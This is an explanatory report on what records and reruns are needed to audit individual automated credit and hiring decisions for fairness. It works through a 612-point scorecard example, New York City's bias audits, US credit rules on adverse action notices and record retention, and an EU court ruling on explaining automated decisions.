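# Determinism requirements for fairness auditing of individual automated decisions

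## What has to be known to check one automated decision?

An automated decision is an outcome for a person, such as a denial of credit, that software produces wholly or mainly on its own. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *What is a credit score?* says companies use credit scores to decide on mortgages, credit cards and car loans, and also in tenant screening and insurance. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) adds welfare, housing, immigration and employment. Fairness auditing checks whether such decisions treat people fairly. Much of this work compares outcomes between groups. But a person who wants to know why software turned her down, and whether it should have, needs someone to recover the computation that produced her result. Computers do not always repeat a computation exactly, and people disagree about whether they must do so before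 anyone can check a single decision.

For example, a lender might assess credit card applications with a scorecard, a table that awards points for an applicant's characteristics. Every applicant starts with 200 base points. One applicant earns another 175 for payment history, 110 for credit utilisation (the share of her available credit that she is using), 95 for length of credit history and 32 for recent inquiries, which reflect new applications for credit. The lender refuses her because her total is 612 and the cutoff is 620.

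*Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the examination manual of the FDIC, a US bank regulator, with text from March 2007, describes real scorecards that work this way. The lender looks up each characteristic in the table, adds the points and extends credit only if the sum is at or above a cut-off score. A total of exactly 620 would have been enough, so the applicant was 8 points short.

### What fixes the result

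An auditor can check the arithmetic in a few seconds, but checking the decision takes longer because the auditor also has to know where each number in the sum came from. The table lists what determined the result, with a hypothetical change to each item.

| Item | On the day of the refusal | If it had been different |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The credit file as it stood that day | Today's file earns 125 for utilisation: 627, approved |
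| Preprocessing | The rules that turn the raw file into the scorecard's inputs | Another rule for missing values puts utilisation in another band |
| Model version | The points table then in force | A revised table gives 105 for length of history: 622, approved |
| Cutoff | 620 | 610: approved with the same 612 points |
| Settings | One scorecard for all applicants, no manual review | Scores from 600 to 619 go to a loan officer, who decides |
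| Seed (the number that starts a random number generator) | None, since a scorecard uses no random numbers | No effect |
| Software and hardware | The program, its libraries and the processor | No effect on whole-number addition, some effect on other models |

The input data are the easiest item to lose. The FDIC chapter calls a score a "numerical snapshot" of a person's estimated risk, and lenders usually update credit files monthly. The CFPB guide says a score may differ with the model, the source of the data and even the day of the calculation. Suppose the applicant pays down a card after the refusal. If the lender runs her application again today, utilisation earns 125 points instead of 110, and the total is 627. The scorecard worked correctly both times, but an auditor who has only today's file will conclude that the lender turned away a qualified applicant. If an applicant's file has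 instead got worse since the decision, a wrongful refusal will look justified.

Preprocessing is easier to overlook, and it can produce the same 15-point difference. The FDIC chapter describes what may happen when a card issuer does not report a customer's credit limit. The scoring model may use her highest past balance instead, which can inflate her utilisation and lower her score. Suppose she owes $1,500 on a card with a $5,000 limit, and her highest past balance was $2,000. Her true utilisation is 30%, but without the limit the model computes 75%. If 30% earns 125 points and 75% earns 110, she is denied the credit card because the limit was missing from her file.

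So a rerun that gives 627 has at least two explanations. She may have paid down her debt, in which case the original refusal followed the rules. Or the issuer may have started to report her limit, in which case the lender judged her on a figure that was wrong from the start. An auditor can tell which happened from the old file and the old rule for missing values, but not from the two totals alone.

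Lenders also change the rule itself. According to the FDIC chapter, moving the cutoff is among the most common adjustments when losses drift, and often the easiest. Some banks keep several cutoffs for different populations, and some set a band of scores in which a person reviews the application. If the score of 612 had fallen in such a band, the loan officer's judgment would be part of the decision and would need its own record. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens rather than relying on written procedures, because daily practice tends to depart from them.

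Software and hardware look like the least promising place to search for an explanation, and for a scorecard they are. In general they belong on the list. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, start from the observation that a model's weights (its learned numbers), its inputs and its threshold do not fully determine its decisions, because the arithmetic matters too: how the machine rounds, and in what order it adds. They write the decision as

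f_c(x) = 1 if s_c(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where x is the applicant's record, t the threshold, and s_c(x) the score under a particular arithmetic set-up c. If the set-up shifts the score by δ from its reference value s, the decision can change only when |s − t| ≤ |δ|. The error has to be at least as large as the distance to the cutoff. For this applicant the distance is 8 and the error is zero, since adding whole numbers of this size involves no rounding. Large neural networks do round. When Zhang and Chu changed only the arithmetic of a language model with 4 billion weights, 41 of its 204,204 decisions changed on one graphics processor and 39 on another.

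The same inequality is a fair guide to the rest of the list. An item can change the outcome only if it can move the score by at least 8 points relative to the cutoff. If the applicant had scored 412, a dispute over 15 points for utilisation would not affect the refusal, though it might affect the lender's stated reasons. An auditor has to know more about cases that are closer to the cutoff.

### Determinism, reproducibility and auditability

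*From Accuracy to Auditability* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in finance, distinguishes three properties. Computational determinism, the strictest, means that the same input, model and computing set-up always give bit-for-bit identical output. Reproducibility requires only that a repeated run give the same decision for the same reasons, even if the wording or the last decimals differ. Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct a decision after the fact and check it.

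The scorecard is deterministic, so a thousand runs on the same file all produce a score of 612. A language model that makes the decision and writes the refusal letter may produce a different letter on each run. If one letter gives the reason as "balances too high relative to limits" and the next as "high use of available credit", the decision is reproducible but not deterministic, because the reason is the same and only the wording differs. If the second letter gives a short credit history as the reason instead, the decision is neither deterministic nor reproducible, even though both runs end in refusal.

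A deterministic system can still be impossible to audit. Suppose the lender overwrites old credit files. The scorecard still gives the same score on every run, but that score is now 627. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) formally distinguishes "current outcome reproducibility", which measures whether today's system gives a stable answer across repetitions, from "historical outcome reproducibility", which measures whether a rerun recreates the action on record from the original date. The lender passes the first test but fails the second, which is the only one that helps the applicant.

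Whether auditability in turn requires reproducibility is less clear. Zhou and colleagues define auditability as requiring at least reproducibility. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses a broader definition that covers any process or design feature that makes an audit possible, including the documentation and access to logs that Cobbe and colleagues call reviewability. Under the broader definition, an outsider could confirm the refusal from the stored file, the points table and the cutoff, without using the lender's software. The two definitions hardly differ for a scorecard, because adding up the points by hand is already a rerun. They differ more for a model with billions of weights, because nobody can redo that calculation by hand. An auditor who does not rerun the model has to trust that the stored output came from the stored input.

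Both approaches depend on a trace, the record of the inputs, versions, settings, random values and intermediate results that led to one decision. Running a past decision again from its trace is called a replay. The intermediate results are worth keeping even for a simple model because they help an auditor locate a discrepancy. If a replay gives a total of 627 instead of 612, the auditor can use the subtotals to trace the 15-point difference to utilisation, which contributed 125 points instead of 110.

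How reliable a replay is depends on which conditions it holds fixed. *DNative-Twin* (2026), a framework for reconstructing decisions by AI agents, sorts these conditions into four groups: which decision it was and the cutoff time for its data, the state of the information and policies it used, the software configuration, and the surrounding environment. The framework logs any condition left open or substituted as a possible source of divergence. In the applicant's case, it would log before the replay that today's credit file is being used in place of the old one.

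### Recorded and lost randomness

Some systems use random numbers when making a decision. Suppose the lender approves a few applicants at random from those who score between 600 and 619, to learn how well such people repay. The applicant scores 612 and is not picked.

An auditor can still check this decision if the lender kept the seed, because the seed fixes every number the generator produces. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues that programmers can always redesign decision software so that all its random choices follow from one small recorded seed. The draw is random from the applicant's point of view, but it is deterministic for a reviewer who has the seed and can replay it to confirm that she lost.

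If the lender did not keep the seed, any result that the draw could have produced is consistent with the rules. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. Nobody can show that a result based on tails was improper, since tails does sometimes come up. A dishonest operator could also rerun the program, thousands of times in minutes, until it produced the result he wanted. Without the seed, a reviewer cannot tell manipulation from bad luck. Even with the seed, the reviewer needs some assurance that the operator did not choose it for the result it gave.

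Recording a seed does not always capture the randomness either. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs by a language-model agent in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. When they set the random number generator once, with the declared seed, 42 of the 71 replays matched the original in printed output, database changes and test result. When they reset the generator to the same seed before every step, 68 matched. The seed alone was not enough because the random numbers used at each step also depended on how far the program had advanced through the generator's sequence. Most of the mismatches were only in the printed output. On database changes and test results alone, 66 replays matched with the generator set once and 70 with it reset before every step. These were app tasks, not decisions about people, but in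 an audit of such decisions, too, whether a replay succeeds depends partly on what the auditor requires it to match.

### Scorecards, tree ensembles and language models

How hard a decision is to check depends on the kind of system. A scorecard looks up points for each input in a table, adds them and compares the total with a cutoff. Anyone with the table and the inputs can repeat the calculation.

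A tree ensemble calculates a score by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree puts the application through a short series of yes-or-no tests (is utilisation above 60%? is the oldest account younger than four years?) and produces a number. The ensembles that Zhang and Chu tested had 300 rounds of trees, each up to six tests deep. None of their decisions changed when only the arithmetic did. Such a model's results are repeatable enough, but it has no row of points for the lender to read out to the applicant. Lenders often get the reasons from a separate explanation program, and the output of some of those programs varies from run to run.

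A large language model receives the application as text and computes a score for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Zhang and Chu named two possible answers in the prompt, took the difference between their scores, converted it to a number between 0 and 1 and applied a threshold. Used this way, the model works much like a scorecard whose table can't be read. In other systems, the model writes out its answer word by word, often choosing at random among the likely words. In still others, it acts as an agent, consulting records and running other programs before it decides.

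An agent can reach the same decision in repeated runs but take different actions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent handled the same faulty record, a trade with a negative price, three times. It decided on quarantine every time but escalated the case to a human only in the first run. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

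The model version is also harder to identify with language models, because many companies rent them from a provider. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) found that behaviour varied under one model name, and that one model's repeatability differed from day to day. A lender that records only its model's name may not know which version it used to refuse an applicant.

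### Two questions for an audit

Fairness auditors check how a lender treats groups, for instance by comparing its approval rates for women and men. They also check how it treated a particular person, and the two checks can give different results. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) illustrates this with six loan applicants. Group fairness requires equal acceptance rates across demographic groups, while individual fairness requires the lender to treat applicants with the same relevant attributes consistently. A lender can have equal acceptance rates and still approve one applicant while rejecting another with the same relevant attributes.

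The two questions are connected, since group rates are calculated from individual outcomes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measured how far information that stands in for a person's sex moved each score in a standard dataset. On average, it raised scores by 7.49 points for the favoured sex and lowered them by 7.95 points for the other, in line with the gap between the groups' outcomes. But the two questions need very different evidence. An auditor can compute an approval rate knowing only each applicant's group and whether the lender refused them, but to tell the refused applicant whether her refusal was right, he needs the 612, the credit file behind it and the rules that turned the file into that number.

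## What does a statistical fairness audit measure, and how much randomness can it absorb?

An auditor who compares groups starts by counting. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the employer's software sends 500 of the men and 400 of the women on to an interview. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through, so it is 0.5 for the men and 0.4 for the women. The impact ratio compares each group with the group that has the highest rate:

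impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

For the women it is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80, and for the men it is 1.

Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline that US federal agencies apply to hiring, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio is exactly 0.80, so this employer passes. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". The legal concept behind the rule is disparate impact, which means harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration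 is attacking protection against disparate impact. US credit rules on disparate impact also changed in 2026. Auditors still calculate the ratio, partly because New York City requires it.

Researchers often use differences instead of ratios. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* defines two of them, which for this employer are:

statistical parity difference = Pr(selected | woman) − Pr(selected | man)

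equal opportunity difference = Pr(selected | qualified woman) − Pr(selected | qualified man)

The statistical parity difference is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10. To calculate the equal opportunity difference, the auditor also has to know who was qualified. Suppose 500 of the men and 375 of the women were qualified, and the software picked 400 of those men and 300 of those women. It picked 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, so the equal opportunity difference is zero even though the impact ratio is 0.80. Employers seldom learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so the equal opportunity difference is hard to calculate in hiring, unlike the impact ratio, which doesn't depend on who was qualified.

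### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states on its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that the employer must also notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool.

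The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, 500 men and 500 women might score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1, while 90 of the top 100 are men. If the employer interviews only the top 100, it will interview 90 men and 10 women, and the audit will not detect the disparity.

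The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that figure, although the figure may help someone sue under other laws. An employer that skips the audit or the notice faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, weights it above every other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets any of these conditions. Of 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

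Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. All of those low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

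DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 report in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

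The law was still in effect in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), and enforcement may soon tighten. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is among the commissioner's early priorities, and the firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools now.

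### What happens when 4% of decisions flip

Suppose the employer runs the same 2,000 applications again and each decision has a 4% chance of flipping, independently of the others. The table gives the expected numbers.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected in the first run | 500 | 400 |
| Selected at first, refused in the second run | −20 | −16 |
| Refused at first, selected in the second run | +20 | +24 |
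| Selected in the second run | 500 | 408 |

The impact ratio goes from 0.80 to 408 / 500 = 0.816. In general, if a group's selection rate is p and the flip rate is ε, the expected new rate is

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p + ε(1 − 2p).

To judge whether a shift of 0.016 is large, an auditor can compare it with the ratio's standard error, a measure of how much the ratio would vary if the employer drew different applicants from the same populations. With n people in each group, the usual approximation is

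standard error ≈ ratio × √[(1 − p₁)/(np₁) + (1 − p₂)/(np₂)]

= 0.80 × √[0.5/500 + 0.6/400] = 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04.

The shift is less than half a standard error, so an auditor would hardly notice it. Yet about 80 of the 2,000 people (4%) got a different answer. About 36 of them lost an interview and 44 gained one.

The ratio barely moves because flips in opposite directions cancel. About 40 women get a new answer, but the number of women selected rises by only 8. The number selected also varies by chance between reruns, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 6 people in each group, which moves the ratio by about 0.016 either way. In groups 100 times as large, the ratio would vary by a tenth as much.

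The shift from 0.80 to 0.816 does not shrink as the groups get larger. With 100,000 people in each group, the standard error would be 0.004, so the same shift would be four standard errors. The shift occurs because random flips move every selection rate towards one half, which narrows the gap between groups, here from 0.10 to 0.092. The effect is larger when few people are selected. If the software selects 50 men and 40 women out of 1,000 each, flipping 4% of decisions gives expected counts of 86 and 76.8, and the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.89. These examples overstate the effect for many real systems, where only scores close to the cutoff can flip and similar numbers may cross it in each direction.

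At a flip rate of 50%, every decision is a coin toss and the expected selection rates are equal. A tool that ignored the applications would therefore do very well in a bias audit. Something similar has happened in New York, where the law allows test data if an employer has too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used made-up applicant scores from a random number generator. Good ratios from such data don't show how the tool treats applicants.

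### When the errors do not cancel

Random variation cancels out less in small groups. If the software selects 10 of 20 men and 8 of 20 women, the ratio is again 0.80, but its standard error is about 0.28. Selecting one more or one fewer woman would change the ratio to 0.90 or 0.70. New York's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, or fewer than 40 people in an audit of 2,000. This avoids misleading ratios but leaves the smallest groups unexamined. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

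*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, shows the limits of a small sample. The agency forwarded none of the 285 non-binary candidates in the sample to employers, but this could be chance. It forwarded only 0.518% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate one would expect one or two out of 285, and none nearly a quarter of the time. The discard rate is better evidence because the gap is too large to attribute to chance. It was 51.9% for non-binary candidates, compared with 35.4% for men and 36.9% for women.

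Flips can also fall mainly on one group. If all 80 affect women and turn selections into refusals, 320 women remain selected and the ratio drops to 0.64, which an auditor would see. If the 80 flips instead fall on women at random in both directions, the expected number of women selected is 416 and the ratio rises to 0.832. The tool then looks fairer than before, even though women face an 8% chance of an arbitrary answer and men face none. To detect this, an auditor would have to rerun the applications and compare flip rates between the groups. The calculation also assumes that flips are independent. If a software change lowers every score slightly, the flips near the cutoff all go in the same direction and don't cancel out.

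Near a legal threshold, a small random variation can change the audit's result. After the 4% flips, the expected number of women selected is 8 above the 400 needed for a ratio of 0.80. The standard deviation of that margin is also about 8, so roughly one rerun in six would fall below 0.80. An employer could run the tool several times and publish the best result. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier warnings about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or the model that gives the most favourable figures.

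Random flips are often a minor problem compared with missing data. In the New York sample, 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if everyone with missing information belonged to a single group. Suppose 100 more people applied to the employer in the example without stating their sex, and all were women. If the software refused them all, the women's rate would be 400 / 1,100 and the ratio 0.73. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 0.91. With this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% under the assumption that applicants with missing information were distributed like the known ones.

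### Training runs that differ only in the seed

Randomness in training changes the model itself, whereas the randomness discussed so far changed only the decisions of a fixed model. The training seed determines, for example, the order in which the model sees the data, and the finished model then decides every case. An auditor who samples more applicants learns more about that one model, but nothing about what another seed would have produced.

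*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews studies in which changing only the random seed caused large changes in fairness measures. In one, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their seeds. They found so much variation in the fairness results that they questioned the value of some common methods for reducing bias. The variation is sometimes small. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) reports five runs of its own method on the same data split. Its demographic parity measure, which compares the groups' rates of favourable predictions, ranged only from 0.917 to 0.931, with a standard deviation of 0.006.

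More recent work examines how seeds affect an auditor's conclusions. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits on US census survey data. Each audit compared five ways of training or adjusting a model and recommended one according to a fixed rule, such as choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups among those that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. With complete demographic data, repeating the audit with a different seed changed the recommendation in 53.8% of pairs. The subgroup with the lowest accuracy also changed in 58.4% of comparisons between runs with different seeds.

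Part of the instability in these figures is ordinary sampling variation, because Tomar's seed also determined which people were in the sample. And when several methods perform almost equally well, a tiny change can alter which one ranks first. The figures therefore do not show that an impact ratio is purely random. Tomar's remedy, which takes little extra work, is to repeat the audit with another seed and publish how often the conclusion changes, as a "seed floor" against which readers can judge other differences. For a hiring tool, a vendor could similarly train the model several times and report the range of impact ratios.

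In New York, it is often hard to tell whether two audits concern the same model. Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024 but, without version numbers, could not tell whether a tool had changed substantially. Rates can also change for reasons other than a change in the model. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, so the narrower gap may reflect stiffer competition for jobs more than fairer treatment. Even two equally accurate models with identical group rates may disagree about individual applicants.

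### Individual errors and group patterns

Suppose the employer's software rejected a qualified woman and selected an unqualified one. If their results were swapped, 400 women would still be selected. The selection rates, the impact ratio and the statistical parity difference would stay the same, so an auditor could not use them to determine which woman the software judged correctly. The equal opportunity difference would change, because only one of the women is qualified, but it is also an average and does not identify her individually.

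Knowing which group is at a disadvantage helps little in finding the people affected. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* tested this on a standard dataset, counting a person as harmed if the software refused them but would have approved them without information that stood in for sex, race or age. Reviewing 5% of decisions, chosen by group, found 6% of the harmed people, while a random 5% would be expected to find about 5%.

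Group rates do not show the cause of a disparity. A ratio of 0.80 could come from the model, from differences in qualifications or from how the employer advertised the job. The auditors in Barcelona lacked data on skills and experience, and could not separate the effects of the applicant pool, the software and the staff who used it.

Still, some discrimination is visible only in the counts. In the example, the gap of 0.10 between men's and women's selection rates is about 4.5 standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An auditor could not find that gap by examining one refusal, however complete the record, because the software also refused half of the men. Randomly flipping 4% of decisions hardly weakens the evidence, since the expected gap is still more than four standard errors.

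An audit's result depends on which decisions the auditor counts together. An employer might select 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women for one job, and 200 of 500 men and 300 of 500 women for another. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the combined data has a ratio of 1. New York's rules allow auditors to combine data from different jobs and different employers. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role, as reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

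The Barcelona audit found the same problem in practice. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, which is no significant disparity. When the auditors looked at separate stages and types of job, however, women's shortlisting rate was only 0.758 times men's for full-time work and 0.786 times men's for jobs in the middle pay range. Among people aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. People over 55 make up 15.6% of the labour force, but the data contained none, so a review of individual refusals could not have uncovered their absence.

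## What does the law require a lender or employer to tell and keep about one decision?

The woman whose credit card application scored 612 against a cutoff of 620 has a legal right in the United States and the European Union to learn why the lender refused her. If she had applied for a job instead, most American employers would not have to tell her why they rejected her. Record-keeping rules differ just as much, and they rarely require keeping everything an auditor would need to repeat a decision.

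### Reasons for a refusal of credit

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lending discrimination based on race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B implements the act. Its notification rule, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives specific reasons or offers to supply them. If the notice only offers them, the applicant has 60 days to ask, and the lender must answer within 30 days of the request.

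The notice must give the principal reasons. Under the regulation, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. A letter that gave only her score of 612 and the cutoff of 620 would therefore be unlawful, though accurate.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason or replace it with one that sounds more sensible. If the applicant lost the points because of her car's age, the notice has to give that reason, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a card. Lenders may use any of several methods to select the principal reasons, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

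The applicant still learns little, because a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. If a missing credit limit inflated her utilisation, the lender can accurately give "credit utilisation" as the reason without revealing the missing limit. She may find out about the missing limit another way, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose that it used a credit report, along with the credit score and up to four or five factors that lowered the score. The lender can't use those factors in place of its own reasons.

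When a person takes part in the decision, the reasons a lender must give depend on the route the application took. If the scorecard alone refused the applicant, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If she passed the scorecard and a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score fell in a band that goes to an officer, the reasons must come from both. The lender therefore needs a record of the route to write the notice reliably.

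The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that the duty to give reasons applies even when a model is too complex for the lender to identify them. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) concluded that lenders using AI may not tick reasons on the bureau's sample forms when those reasons are inaccurate. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second.

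The bureau withdrew its explanation of the duty, but it did not withdraw the regulation or its commentary, which require accurate reasons. The Federal Reserve's copy of the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended in July 2026, applies the rules to "all methods of credit evaluation". It also notes that ECOA protects lenders from civil liability if they follow the commentary in good faith, which gives them a practical reason to follow it. A lender that cites complexity as an excuse no longer faces a circular to the contrary, but it would still have to explain how a notice without accurate reasons complies with the regulation.

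### Records of a credit decision

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep records of a consumer application for 25 months after they notify the applicant, and usually 12 months for business credit. The records include the application, any other recorded information the lender used to evaluate it, the notice and the reasons. If the lender learns it is under investigation or is served with a lawsuit, it must keep the records until the matter ends.

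A lender that overwrites an old credit file within that time would probably break this rule, because it used the file to evaluate the applicant. But under the commentary, a lender whose system decides mechanically, using only the information entered into it, can comply by keeping just that information. Neither the regulation nor the commentary expressly requires the lender to keep the points table, the cutoff, the rule for missing values or the software version. An auditor could therefore have all of the applicant's data and still be unable to reproduce the score of 612.

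The same section requires a lender that mails credit offers to preselected people to keep the criteria it used to choose them, including those that determine who will actually get credit. It also requires a lender that tests itself for discrimination to keep its methodology. It has no matching provision for ordinary applications. A plaintiff could argue that a points table is recorded information that the lender used to evaluate her, but the comment on automated decisions supports the opposite reading.

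A lender with a computerised system need not keep paper copies of documents, such as adverse action notices, if it can "regenerate all pertinent information" in time for an examination. The lender can satisfy this comment by reprinting a stored letter, without rerunning the decision. If a language model wrote the letter and the lender saved only the prompt, a second run might produce a different letter, and the lender would have no copy of what it sent. The lender can avoid this problem by saving the letter, even if the model is not deterministic.

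### The 2026 rule on group effects

Regulation B previously also supported claims of disparate impact through its "effects test". A lender could defend a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that a less harmful practice could not reasonably meet that need equally well.

The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule issued on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. Under the new commentary, using neutral criteria is a violation only if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis.

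The bureau mainly argues that the act's wording does not support the old test. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It points out that Congress modelled the act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted claims based on such a test, and then amended the act several times without rejecting a reading that regulators and courts had shared for 50 years. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule, though not to suspend it in the meantime. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

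The rule kept the duty to give reasons. According to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), it changed three subjects: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC confirms that it did not change the provisions on adverse action notices and record retention.

Other laws still support claims about group effects. For mortgages, home equity loans and similar credit, plaintiffs can use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on these claims, but the court based its decision on the statute. The Fair Housing Act would not help the credit card applicant, who would have to rely on state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes.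 *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general announced on September 17, 2026 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending and employment. A court could also reject the bureau's reading of ECOA, because federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

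If the bureau's reading stands, a plaintiff who relies on ECOA alone will have to show that the lender treated her differently. The amended commentary is not entirely clear about whether this requires intent. One passage still makes different treatment illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent", while the new passage on proxies requires intention. A model that has learned to use postcodes as a stand-in for race, without anyone planning it, would seem to fall outside the new passage. A low approval rate for one group would no longer be enough by itself, so plaintiffs would depend more on records of individual decisions and on documents showing why developers chose a variable.

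### A European refusal over ten euros a month

In the leading EU case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, found her not creditworthy enough. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

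The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the company provided nothing further. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, another court noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The phone operator had apparently acted on a different profile from the one the company disclosed to her.

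In February 2025, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the operator had relied on a different profile, she could obtain it through her right of access to personal data, and the company would also have to explain why the two results differed. Reproducing the good score exactly would not have helped her, because the calculation behind it was not the reason she lost the contract.

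The company has to describe its method so that the person can understand which of her data it used, however complex the method is. The court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The credit card lender could do this by telling its applicant that she would have scored 627 and received the card if her utilisation had been 30%.

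An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted much more disclosed, including the formula, the value that CK received for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could verify all this, he also asked for a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. The European court did not make these disclosures a general requirement. It held that a company that pleads trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. The authority or court may therefore receive the material needed to check the explanation given to the applicant.

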